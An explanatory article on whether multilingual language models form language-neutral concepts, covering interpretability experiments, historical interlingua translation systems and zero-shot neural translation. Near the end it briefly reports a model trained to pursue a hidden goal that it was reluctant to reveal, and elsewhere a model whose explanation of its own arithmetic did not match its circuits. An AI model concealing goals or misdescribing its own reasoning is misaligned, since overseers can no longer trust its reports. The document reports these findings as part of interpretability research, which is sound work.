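# Language-Independent Reasoning Inside AI Models: Effects on Multilingual Ability and Interpretability

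## What would it mean for a model to reason independently of any language?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most of that text is English, yet people use the models in dozens of languages, and a question in French usually gets an answer in French. It is harder to tell which language, if any, the model works in between reading the question and writing the answer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, list three possibilities: the model works in a space centred on English (or whichever language dominated its training), in a space specific to the language of the input, or in a space that belongs to no language. In the third case, the model would need words only to read the input and write the output.

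The idea is older than language models. Machine translation engineers tried to design an interlingua, a language-neutral representation of meaning from which a program could produce text in any of the languages it covered. Developers don't design an interlingua for ordinary language models, so if a model has one, it developed during training, and researchers have to look for it inside the model.

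### One French sentence, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for *The opposite of "small" is "*).

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The word *contraire* takes more than one token. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, which becomes the starting hidden state at that position. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token position. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,560 entries, and 34 layers update it in sequence.

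Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so that the state at the last quotation mark can take up something from *contraire* and *petit*. A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Both steps add their result to what is already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different symbols, as

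h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. After the last layer the model rescales the state at the final position and multiplies it by a large table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token a score s. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

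Suppose the vocabulary held only *grand*, with a score of 3, and *big*, with a score of 1. Their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one. Its input and output are words, but nothing in the arithmetic requires the lists of numbers in between to represent French words.

To see what the lists contained, Lindsey and colleagues replaced part of the model with a more legible stand-in made of "features", components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. The early layers combined the pieces of *contraire* into features that respond to the same idea in other languages. At *petit*, features for small size became active. In the middle layers, at the final position, features for antonyms helped turn small into large. Separate features, which respond to cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text,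 tracked the language and led to the answer *grand*. English and Chinese versions of the sentence activated much the same features. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three versions, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The method gives the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, including this one.

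### The three-stage account

Researchers often summarize traces like this in three stages. Early layers map the input language into a shared concept space, a region of hidden states where the same meaning has nearly the same representation whatever language expressed it. Middle layers work on the concepts, and late layers map the result into the output language. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes much recent work in these terms. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) gave an earlier version in which the middle stage was in English. English would then be a pivot language, one used between input and output, and the model would have no language-neutral stage.

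Lindsey and colleagues also checked the account on longer texts. They ran paragraphs and their translations through the model. For each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. This overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small at both ends, as the three-stage account predicts.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, report something that looks at first like a refutation. They trained a simple classifier to name the language of a sentence from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Across more than 200 languages its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below about 0.88. The middle layers of that model plainly do not shed the language. But a list of 2,048 numbers has room for a concept and a language at once,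 and Martins and Dunn say themselves that their result does not rule out shared concepts. Schut and colleagues make the point with a sum:

h("capital of Canada") = h_Ottawa + h_English

h("hoofdstad van Canada") = h_Ottawa + h_Dutch

They blended pairs of states like these and found that accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies of the two languages. If the sum is even roughly right, neutrality is a property of the Ottawa term, so it is a mistake to ask whether the whole hidden state is neutral.

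The order of events is also less tidy than the three-stage account suggests. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, examined how the hidden state at the last position of a prompt can change the output. In Gemma 3 4B, a push towards English appears at layers 15 and 16, the content of the sentence at layer 17, and the choice of a specific non-English language only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order at different depths. A bias towards English therefore appears in the middle of the supposedly neutral layers.

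### Facts, circuits and wordless reasoning

The claim that a model "thinks in a universal language" may mean any of three things, and people tend to take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Reasoning independently of any language may mean that the model stores each fact once and uses that copy in every language. The natural test is to teach a model something only in Finnish and then ask about it in Polish. A correct answer would be an example of cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses knowledge or skills learned from data in one language to work in another.

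They may instead mean that the same circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task, process every language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives evidence of this for grammar. Interventions fitted to subject–verb agreement in English also affected agreement in other languages, and did so more than control interventions. But a model could use the same circuits for grammar in every language and still produce facts in English that it cannot produce in Welsh. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the Haiku work, suggests from the shared circuits that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. That may well be true, but the "opposite of small" prompts cannot show it, because the training text surely contained that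 pair of words in French, English and Chinese.

Or they may mean that long reasoning proceeds without words. Haiku can do short, two-step reasoning this way. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin", and when they replaced them with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it has to write a token. For longer problems, it usually writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in text that precedes the answer. Latent reasoning would keep those steps in hidden states, and some designs allow more of them by running the same layers several times. Even then, the hidden states might lean towards English at every step, so the reasoning would not necessarily be language-neutral.

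### Neutral between languages, readable by people

Whether a representation is specific to one language is separate from whether people can read it, and all four combinations occur. Assuming that a language-independent representation must be unreadable is a related mistake.

Körner and colleagues build a fairly language-neutral representation of the concept of a mill. They give a model prompts that translate the word from Spanish to English, from Polish to Russian and so on, then average the hidden states at that word across the prompts. Averaging should remove most of what is specific to any one language, and the result is a list of numbers that people can't read.

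| | People can read it | People cannot read it directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral between languages** | A statement in a designed interlingua, for a reader who knows the notation | The averaged hidden state for "mill" in the work of Körner and colleagues |
| **Particular to one language** | A chain of thought written in English | A late-layer hidden state of a model about to write a French word |

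Readability depends on the available tools, so the same representation can be classified differently as tools change. Lindsey and colleagues label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and a good label makes part of a language-neutral state legible. The logit lens, a cruder tool, treats a middle-layer state as if it were a final-layer state and lists the words it most resembles. Because the lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, it will produce words of some language even for a state that favours none. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) addresses this concern about the "latent language" that researchers see in middle layers.

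A readable explanation may also be inaccurate. When Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its circuits had actually estimated the rough sum along one path and computed the last digit along another.

### Why correlations are weak evidence

The classifier of Martins and Dunn is a probe, a small model that predicts some property from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*. The layer formula above suggests one reason. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information added by an early layer can remain after the last layer that uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as "leftover" information.

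*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation of causal inference to distinguish probes from interventions. A probe compares p(y | h) with p(y) to test whether knowing the hidden state h helps to predict the behaviour y. An intervention compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y) to test whether the behaviour changes when someone overwrites h with another value, h′. Even if h predicts y, some earlier cause may have produced both.

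The two answers can differ. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts objects in a picture. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the model's summary token with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in that token's state from another picture had no effect until the final layers. Swapping the states of the tokens for individual objects did flip the answer in the middle layers, although probes got little from those tokens there.

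That is an image model, but Qian and Scherrer found the same split in language models. They broke hidden states down into features and measured how much of a given difference the top 50 explained. For closely related languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, the top 50 explained 91 to 95% of the difference late in the network, so the distinction is clearly encoded. But overwriting the state at the last position switched the output language in only 6 to 7% of cases, compared with 0 to 3% with no intervention. For the push towards English, the top 50 explained only about half of the difference, yet overwriting the state put 76 to 97% of outputs into English.

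Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another, and the averaged "mill" state shows why this can establish more than a probe can. Körner and colleagues insert the average into a prompt that asks for the French translation of the Estonian word *seelik*, "skirt". If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the inserted state has changed the concept but not the output language. None of the prompts used to compute the average involved French, so a state that held only the Spanish or Russian word would be very unlikely to have this effect.

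Interventions can mislead too. An edit may have side effects, which is why *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, applies six kinds of edit to the same states. Some edits are also far from anything the model would do by itself. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to apply the synonym features at six times their normal strength to turn antonyms into synonyms in the French sentence. When Qian and Scherrer patched in states from an unrelated sentence as a control, the switch to English was just as strong as with the matching sentence, so it did not depend on the sentence's content. Without that control, it would have been easy to credit the improved translations to shared meaning. A failed patch, in turn, is little evidence against shared meaning, because the information may sit at other token positions.

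### What depends on the answer

For speakers of low-resource languages, which have little text or speech available for training, the practical issue is how much a model has to learn from their own language. EuroLLM, the open European model that Körner and colleagues studied, took half of its data from English in the main phase of training and around 1% each from Estonian and Finnish. If the model stores facts and skills in a form shared across languages, the Estonian text only has to teach it to convert between Estonian and that form. If not, the Estonian text has to supply the facts again. Either way, the model needs some training data in a language. It largely failed to translate even single words when tested on Welsh and Swahili, which were absent from its training data.

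The answer also affects how to fix a model's failures in other languages. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) found that when the middle layers already held a correct answer, it was mostly in a language other than the one requested. The requested language took over only in about the last four layers. A model that fails at that stage has the answer but cannot produce it in the user's language, so training it on more facts would not help much, though training it to produce the language better might. Qian and Scherrer likewise suspect that some failures in low-resource languages come from how and when the model settles on a language. Schut and colleagues worry that a model that makes its key choices in representations close to English may bring English-speaking assumptions into its answers in other languages, in a way users cannot see.

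If models reason in a form shared across languages, people who inspect them might be able to use a warning sign learned from English text on Swahili text too, without building a separate tool for each language. Anthropic reports that researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found features for it by examining the model's internals. A written chain of thought is imperfect but takes much less work to check than hidden states. If more of the reasoning moved into hidden states, inspectors would depend on tools that in 2025, by Anthropic's estimate, took a few hours of human effort on a prompt of a few dozen words.

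## How did designed interlinguas work, and where did they fall short?

Before translation programs learned from examples, engineers wrote their rules and dictionaries by hand, and had to decide how much of that work to repeat for each pair of languages. In *Machine Translation*, a brief history of the field, Hutchins (1995) distinguishes three basic designs. A direct system from Russian to English uses a large bilingual dictionary and analyses the Russian only as far as it needs to produce the English. A transfer system converts the Russian sentence into an abstract representation based on Russian, converts that into an equivalent one based on English, and then generates the English text. An interlingual system converts the Russian into a representation common to all the languages it handles and generates the English from that, so no part of the system is specific to the Russian-English pair.

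The case for an interlingua was largely that translating among many languages would take fewer programs. Direct translation among n languages requires a separate translator for each combination of source and target, or n(n−1) in total. With an interlingua, each language needs one converter in and one converter out, or 2n in total. Both approaches require six programs for three languages. For the European Union's 24 official languages, direct translation requires 552 translators, while an interlingua requires 48 converters. Adding a 25th language would take 48 more translators or two more converters.

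But any hub reduces the number of modules in the same way, even an ordinary language. In Tucker's (1984) example, a seven-language system with Greek as the hub needs 12 modules, while direct translation needs 42. A neutral code therefore needs some other advantage, presumably that it preserves meaning better than Greek would. Counting modules also assumes that each one takes the same amount of work, and Hutchins notes that the interlingua itself becomes much more complex.

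### Three designed systems

Distributed Language Translation (DLT) began in 1979 as an idea of the Dutch software engineer Witkam. In *History and Heritage of the DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project*, Witkam (2006) recalls thinking that Esperanto, a planned language with very regular grammar, could serve as the intermediate language for translation among all the languages of the European Community. Esperanto has speakers and novels, so DLT's intermediate language falls somewhere between a pivot language and a designed interlingua. Witkam at first planned to use a modified version of Esperanto with no ambiguities. His employer, the software company BSO, and the Dutch government funded a six-year pilot project from 1984.

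The prototype translated English into French. As Witkam explained in *DLT*, a 1988 overview, the program parsed an English sentence in every way the grammar allowed and turned each parse into Esperanto, sometimes producing many candidates. It ranked these using about 75,000 pairs of related Esperanto words, then paraphrased the remaining candidates in English and asked the user to pick the right one. A second set of rules turned the Esperanto into French, with no one available to answer questions. Witkam also wanted an interlingua that linguists and dictionary makers could read directly, because they would have to maintain the system for years.

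ULTRA, a prototype from New Mexico State University, translated between Chinese, English, German, Japanese and Spanish through a notation that nobody speaks (Farwell and Wilks, 1991). For a Japanese phrase about an engineer, the notation lists the phrase's grammatical role (subject), its role in the action (agent) and its role in the conversation (topic). It also records that the engineer is human and that the listener can identify the person, and it labels the word sense "engineer1_1". Each language had its own grammar, which was used to convert text to notation and back.

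Choosing the right representation of a sentence was harder than writing it down. Farwell and Wilks give the example "The speaker reached the central point of his paper", in which five words are ambiguous. "Speaker" may mean a loudspeaker or an orator, and "reach" may mean "extend to" or "achieve". Their method looks for the combination of senses that makes the most coherent scene, but they were still adapting it to ULTRA's notation when they wrote.

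Universal Networking Language (UNL) began in 1996 at the United Nations University in Tokyo and later moved to the UNDL Foundation in Geneva. It represents a sentence as a network, in which labelled links connect concepts called Universal Words. The UNDL Foundation's *The Universal Networking Language (UNL) Specifications* (2003) include an encoding of "I can hear a dog barking outside". With some of the labels removed, it comes to four lines:

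| UNL, shortened | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `aoj(hear.@ability, I)` | "I" is the one who hears, and is able to |
| `obj(hear, :01)` | The object of the hearing is unit 01 |
| `agt:01(bark, dog(icl>mammal))` | In unit 01, a dog does the barking |
| `plc:01(bark, outside(icl>place))` | In unit 01, the barking happens outside |

The label "icl" means "a kind of", so "dog(icl>mammal)" rules out other senses of the English word. Grouping the last two lines as unit 01 shows that the speaker hears the whole event, a dog barking outside.

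Even this small example follows English rather closely. English speakers say "I can hear" where French speakers usually just say *j'entends*, "I hear". Someone encoding the French sentence would probably have left out the ability label, so the two networks would differ even though the sentences mean the same thing.

### One river or two

French has two words for what English calls a "river". A *fleuve* flows into the sea, and a *rivière* flows into another river. If an interlingua has one code for both, the program loses that detail when it encodes a French text about a *fleuve*, and it cannot recover it when translating into another language that makes the same distinction.

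If the interlingua has two codes, it loses nothing from the French. But the English converter then has to choose between them for every instance of "river", and English texts often leave out where the water goes. It has to choose even when the only target language is Spanish, where *río* covers both. More generally, Hutchins notes that an interlingua program must resolve every ambiguity in the source text, because the result must be translatable into any language. A transfer system can leave differences in vocabulary to the stage that handles a particular language pair.

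A designer could add a more general code for English and leave the choice of a specific word to the French converter. *Capturing Language-Specific Semantic Distinctions in Interlingua-based MT* (Barnett, Mani, Rich and colleagues, 1991) defends a similar approach, treating mismatches between languages as problems of generating text and letting the generator use the source for guidance. This would work for a sentence about a river reaching the Atlantic, but a sentence about a picnic by the river wouldn't give the generator enough information to choose. When the context gave too few clues, DLT used a default, such as the least specific word available.

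A target language can also lack distinctions that the interlingua makes. In *How MT Works*, Hovy notes that the language of the Dani people of New Guinea has two colour words, one for dark and cool colours and one for light and warm ones. He asks how you would tell a Dani shopkeeper that you prefer the strawberry-red shirt to the pink one. An interlingua could represent both colours exactly, but the generator would still have to express the difference in a roundabout way.

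One such case is easy to handle, but a general-purpose system has to deal with thousands. Boguslavsky (2005), in *Some Lexical Issues of UNL*, calls vocabulary one of the central problems for any artificial language meant to represent meaning across natural languages. Ronaldo Martins (2012), who worked at the UNDL Foundation, gives the example of the English noun "book". A standard dictionary database lists ten senses, and he needs four different Portuguese words to cover them. He concludes that if UNL tried to preserve every difference of this kind, it would have to register every word of every language. Salam, Uchida (who designed UNL) and Nishino largely accept this requirement in *Multilingual Universal Word Explanation Generation from UNL Ontology*. They hold that a common language needs words for all the concepts in all the world's languages, and that only native speakers can supply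 them, which would be difficult for a small language community with few linguists.

In practice the designers started with English. UNL had more than 63,000 Universal Words when Martins examined it, including separate entries for "behavior" and "behaviour", and for "begin", "commence" and "start". ULTRA's developers took much of their core vocabulary from the *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English*. Both systems drew many of their supposedly neutral concepts from distinctions that English makes, even though neither used English as a pivot language.

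Martins proposed replacing UNL's English labels with numbers. He argued that the labels were misleading, because the official meaning of "apple(icl>fruit)" comes from its links to other concepts, not from what an English reader understands by "apple". Numbers would be more neutral. They would also be harder to read, but he thought editing software could make up for that. An interlingua can in principle be both neutral and readable, but here the designers had to give up some readability for neutrality.

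### What the systems achieved, and at what cost

In January 1987, DLT took a demanding test in which it translated four unseen English texts into French, and judges compared its choice of words with those of professional translators. The team had received a vocabulary list months earlier, with extra words added to hide the subject. Witkam says the system passed "reasonably". The test covered 600 content words and ignored grammar, so the result is weak evidence of how DLT would have handled ordinary documents. The prototype that BSO showed to the press that December was slow and had a vocabulary of 2,000 English words.

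The next stage would have cost far more. BSO's estimates ranged from 18 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro) for simplified text in four languages to over 200 million for unrestricted text in twelve. Twelve languages need only 24 converters, so the larger plan would have cost more than 8 million ECU per converter. BSO looked for a partner among publishers and computer companies, found none, and ended the pilot in 1990.

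By then the team had found that context and large collections of translated text resolved ambiguity better than a tidier language did, so it had dropped nearly all of the changes to Esperanto. Ordinary Esperanto also had the advantage that people had already translated texts into it. Witkam himself came to think that Esperanto was no longer the key to the technology.

ULTRA had a vocabulary of about 10,000 word senses in each language and could handle most basic sentence types. When its grammar failed on a sentence, it could relax the rules in several ways, and as a last resort it translated word by word. Farwell and Wilks report no measure of translation quality. UNL's developers avoided much of the ambiguity by having people encode the text with help from software. Programs then generated text from the encoding, which made UNL mainly a way to publish one document in several languages. Arnold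 (1994) observed in *Machine Translation Engines* that many of the better-established commercial systems still used older designs without an interlingua.

### Google's translator and the learned interlingua

Translation systems that learned from examples eliminated most of the hand-coding, but in theory they still needed a separate model for each source and target language pair. For the more than 100 languages Google supported by 2016, that meant about 10,000 models. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, instead trained one neural network on several language pairs at once. They added a marker at the start of each input to name the target language, without changing the network's design or specifying an intermediate representation.

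They then tested the network on a language combination that was not in its training data, which they called zero-shot translation. The main test was Portuguese to Spanish. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one.

| Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | 21.62 |
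| Zero-shot, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| Through English, with two separate translations | 30.91 |
| A model trained directly on Portuguese→Spanish | 31.50 |
| The second zero-shot model after some direct training | 31.77 |

It was a surprise that zero-shot translation worked at all, but it was still clearly worse than translating through English. The gap was wider for unrelated languages. Spanish to Japanese scored 9.14 directly and 18.00 through English. The network also had to have seen both languages in training, so the method didn't work for entirely new ones. The more practical result may be that the network needed little direct training afterwards to improve. In a separate experiment, a short extra round of training raised the Ukrainian-to-Russian score from 16.73 to 29.92.

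Johnson and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the network had learned a form of interlingua. One was the three-point difference between the zero-shot models. The second model's extra data ran from Spanish to English and from English to Portuguese, the opposite of the direction in the test, and they believed it could help only if the languages shared a representation. But some of the gain may have come from the second model learning to use the marker. In the first model's training data, Portuguese was always translated into English and English into Spanish, so the network didn't need the marker. In the second model's data, English could be translated into either Spanish or Portuguese, so the network had to use the marker.

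They also took 74 sentences with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean, translated them in all six directions, and recorded the network's internal states at each step. When they reduced these states to points in a three-dimensional plot, the points mostly clustered by meaning, whatever the language. For Portuguese and Spanish, however, many zero-shot translations formed a large cluster of their own, away from the same sentences in the directions the network had trained on, and these tended to be the worse translations. The further a zero-shot translation lay from its trained counterpart, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.42).

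Johnson and colleagues made a fairly modest claim in their abstract, that their analysis "hints at" a universal interlingua. Their pictures show that states with similar meanings lie close together, but they did not alter the states to see whether the translation changed. Later work on general-purpose language models gives more reason for caution, since Martins and Dunn, like Qian and Scherrer, found traces of particular languages even in the middle layers.

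### Where people still design meaning representations

Linguists and volunteers still build meaning representations by hand, though rarely as the middle step of a general translator. In Uniform Meaning Representation, for example, linguists annotate sentences as networks of concepts, somewhat as in UNL. They have applied the scheme to languages as different as English, Chinese, Arapaho and Navajo. Researchers can use the annotated sentences to compare languages and to train and test programs that extract meaning from text. The scheme uses the same relations and grammatical categories across languages but takes most of its concepts from each language's own words. Its designers therefore don't need to find a universal vocabulary, but a program generating English from a French network containing *fleuve* would still need a way to map that word to "river".

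Abstract Wikipedia, a project of the Wikimedia Foundation, is closer to the original ambition. Contributors write an article's content once in a language-neutral form, and functions written by other volunteers turn it into text in each language. The project relies on numbered entries in Wikidata, Wikimedia's shared database, for many of its concepts, much as Martins wanted to replace English words with numbers. Because people write the neutral form directly, no program has to work out what an ambiguous source sentence meant. But every language needs its own grammar functions and word lists, and speakers of a small language will get readable articles only after someone has written them.

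## Do multilingual models form shared concepts without being designed to?

Johnson and colleagues only observed the internal states of Google's translator. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) altered the internal states of Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, and recorded how its translations changed. Meta trained the model mostly on English text, but it can translate single words if the prompt includes a few examples.

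### Copying a concept from one prompt into another

Each prompt contains five finished translations and one unfinished one. An English-to-French prompt might include `English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"` and end with `English: "cloud" - Français: "`, which the model should complete with *nuage*. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, here "nu", and accepted the first token of any listed synonym.

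Activation patching needs two prompts. In the main example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state at its last position after some layer j.
2. Run the target prompt as far as layer j and overwrite the hidden state at its last position with the saved one.
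3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record how likely the model is to write "book" or "lemon" in Italian or Chinese.

Dumas and colleagues repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts. The answer depended on the layer.

| Layer of the copied state | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | The Chinese word for "lemon", as without patching |
| 12–16 | *limone*, the Italian word for "lemon" |
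| 17–31 | *libro*, the Italian word for "book" |

Up to layer 11, overwriting the last position does no harm because it holds nothing specific to the translation, and later layers can still get that information from the rest of the target prompt. From layer 12, the copied state contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The model therefore produces the Italian word for "lemon", the concept in the target prompt. By layer 17, the last position also contains the concept of a book, so copying it transfers both the language and the concept.

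In this task, the model determines the output language before the concept, but this order may not hold in general. Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma 3 4B determined the content before the specific non-English language, and Dumas and colleagues mention work that also found the opposite order in factual recall.

The table fits two accounts of how the model translates. The model might represent the concept separately from the language and then express it in whatever language the prompt requires, as in the interlingual design of the last section. Or it might represent only language-specific concepts, such as "book in German", and have a routine for turning German concepts into Italian ones, as in the direct design.

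Copying to a different position gives slightly stronger evidence. Instead of overwriting the state at the end of the prompt, the researchers overwrote the state at the French word for "lemon" with the state from the German word for "book", at layer j and all later layers. They left the instruction to answer in Chinese unchanged, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "book". This worked only if the copying began by layer 15, because after that the end of the prompt had already picked up "lemon". A concept from a German word can therefore come out in Chinese, but a model with a German-to-Chinese routine could produce the same result.

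### Averaging over languages

To tell the two accounts apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages, then inserted the average.

Suppose a hidden state has only four numbers, the first two for meaning and the last two for language. The meaning part for "book" is (4, 1), and the language parts for German, Spanish and Russian are (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −3).

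| Word | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| *Buch* (German) | (4, 1, 2, 1) |
| *libro* (Spanish) | (4, 1, −1, 2) |
| *kniga* (Russian) | (4, 1, −1, −3) |
| Average | (4, 1, 0, 0) |

For k languages, the general form is

(1/k) Σ (meaning + languageᵢ) = meaning + (1/k) Σ languageᵢ

The meaning part remains in the average because it is the same in every language. The language parts cancel exactly in this example, but they may not in a real model. Without Russian, for instance, the average would be (4, 1, 0.5, 1.5), which includes a leftover language part. That part would be the same for "lemon" as for "book", so the two concepts would still be just as easy to tell apart.

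Suppose instead that the model had no shared concept of "book" and used an unrelated code for it in each language, say (4, 1), (−3, 2) and (−1, −3). The average would be (0, 0), which contains no information about "book" that the model could translate.

In Llama 2 7B, using the average instead of a state from a single prompt raised the probability of the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages did not raise it, so the mix of languages seems to matter, not just the number of prompts. The same improvement appeared in other models, including Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual, and the much larger Llama 2 70B.

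This is good evidence for shared concepts, but it has two weaknesses. One of the five source prompts had Chinese as its input language, so the average included a state from the word the model was supposed to produce. The toy example also exaggerates how much averaging would hurt without shared concepts. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so the average could hold five unrelated codes, each at a fifth of its strength, and the model might still be able to use them. It is harder to explain why the model would then do better than before, unless each code separately pushed it towards the same Chinese word.

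In a further test, Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into prompts for a definition, so the model had to write more than one word. They used a separate program to measure how close these definitions were to those in a multilingual dictionary. The definitions were as close as, or slightly closer than, the ones the model wrote when it saw the word itself. For English and French definitions, the averaged states came only from words in other languages.

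### Can language and meaning be pulled apart?

The toy example assumes that a hidden state is the sum of a language part and a meaning part. If that is roughly right, a simple probe should detect the language at any layer. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, identified the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding in six models. More flexible probes did less than one percentage point better on average.

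Martins and Dunn go further on the basis of a similar finding, concluding that language, rather than content, dominates every layer. They ran parallel sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French through Llama 3.2 1B, and averaged the states for each language to find its centre. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 to 99% of sentences were nearest to the centre for their own language.

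But their test would almost certainly have produced these clusters even if the languages shared meanings perfectly. The sentences are translations of one another, so the three centres average over the same content and differ only in what the language adds. In the toy example, let "lemon" be (1, 4) and let the corpus consist of "book" and "lemon" in German and Spanish. The German centre is then (2.5, 2.5, 2, 1) and the Spanish centre is (2.5, 2.5, −1, 2). The squared distance from *Buch* is 4.5 to the German centre and 14.5 to the Spanish centre, so *Buch* falls in the German cluster even though its meaning part is identical to that of *libro*. Martins and Dunn compared angles rather than distances, but angles give the same result here. The clusters, like the results of their 200-language classifier, are therefore no evidence against shared concepts.

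Whether the two parts are really separate is a question about directions. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, looked for a direction for each change of language in Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For English to French, they took pairs of words that translate each other, subtracted the English word's row in the unembedding matrix from the French word's row, and averaged the differences. They compared two such directions a and b with the formula

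⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ records how the rows of the matrix vary together. Including Σ corrects for patterns that run through the whole vocabulary and would make unrelated directions look alike. A result near zero means that the directions are roughly at right angles, which the researchers take as a sign that one can change without the other.

The directions for two changes of language were mostly close to perpendicular when the changes had no language in common. They overlapped more when the languages were related. Directions involving German also overlapped with one for capital letters, presumably because German capitalizes its nouns.

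This supports less of the toy example than it may seem to. Of the 31 directions, 28 were changes of language, so the study mainly tested whether languages are separate from one another. One of the other three was the change from male to female, and French and Spanish text overlapped along it, as they should if it carries no information about language. Three directions are too few to show that meaning in general is separate from language. Marinov and colleagues also acknowledge that near-right angles can arise by chance in spaces with so many dimensions. And the unembedding matrix is at the output end of the model, where the model has to tell languages apart to write the right word, so a clean separation there is weak evidence about the middle layers.

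Adding one of these directions to a state shifted the next-token probabilities as expected, but gave only limited control over the text the model went on to write. All eight languages tested are European and use the Latin alphabet. The sum is a useful approximation for now, but nobody has shown that it holds for meaning in general.

### Better translations, or different ones?

Surprisingly, a model can translate better from a blend of languages than from a single word. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. Körner and colleagues examined individual answers from EuroLLM and found a more ordinary explanation for some of the gains.

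The French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without patching, EuroLLM sometimes translated it as "avocado" when the test expected "attorney". When researchers patched in an averaged state from other languages, it switched to "attorney". Few languages use one word for both, so the average carried only the "lawyer" meaning. The patch supplied the intended sense, which the original prompt did not, so the switch doesn't show that the model became better at translating *avocat*. For the Spanish *mañana*, patching changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow", and both are correct.

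Patching also discouraged copying. EuroLLM tended to repeat French words that look like English ones, so it left *tour* as "tour". With the averaged state, it wrote "tower". This corrected the error, but again by switching the model from copying to translating.

These cases still lend some support to the main conclusion, because a hint taken from other languages changed the English answer in a sensible way. That would be hard to explain if the model had separate concepts for each language. But the cases also show that a higher score after patching is a poor measure of how good the shared concepts are.

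Körner and colleagues' method is also stricter in other ways. Their averages left out English and, as in the "mill" example, both languages of the target prompt. They scored whole words, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. They used 398 different nouns from a human-translated list that includes abstract and rare words, while Dumas and colleagues used words for common things that can be pictured.

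Patching can itself lower accuracy, which is another reason not to conclude much from a failed patch. In a control experiment, the researchers took a single state from a prompt with the same two languages as the target prompt and inserted it into the target prompt. In principle this should have worked about as well as asking for the translation directly, but accuracy was the same or lower, and it fell most for languages with little training data. Körner and colleagues suggest that traces of the target prompt's own word remain after patching.

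A successful patch shows only that the inserted state was enough to bring out the concept in that prompt. The state could still have contained language-specific information without it interfering with the result. Nor does a successful patch show what happens with concepts that lack an equivalent in other languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, roughly the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, which Dumas and colleagues mention but did not test. Both studies patched single words, so they cannot establish that a model handles a paragraph or an argument in the same way.

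### Early in training, and unevenly

Körner and colleagues tested 26 of the copies of EuroLLM that its developers saved during training. The first came after about 48 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the total. Throughout the series, patching in an averaged concept worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, for most pairs of languages. Each comparison is with the model's own translations at the same stage, which were often poor early on. So the shared concepts seem to be available about as soon as the model can translate at all, though they are not yet very good.

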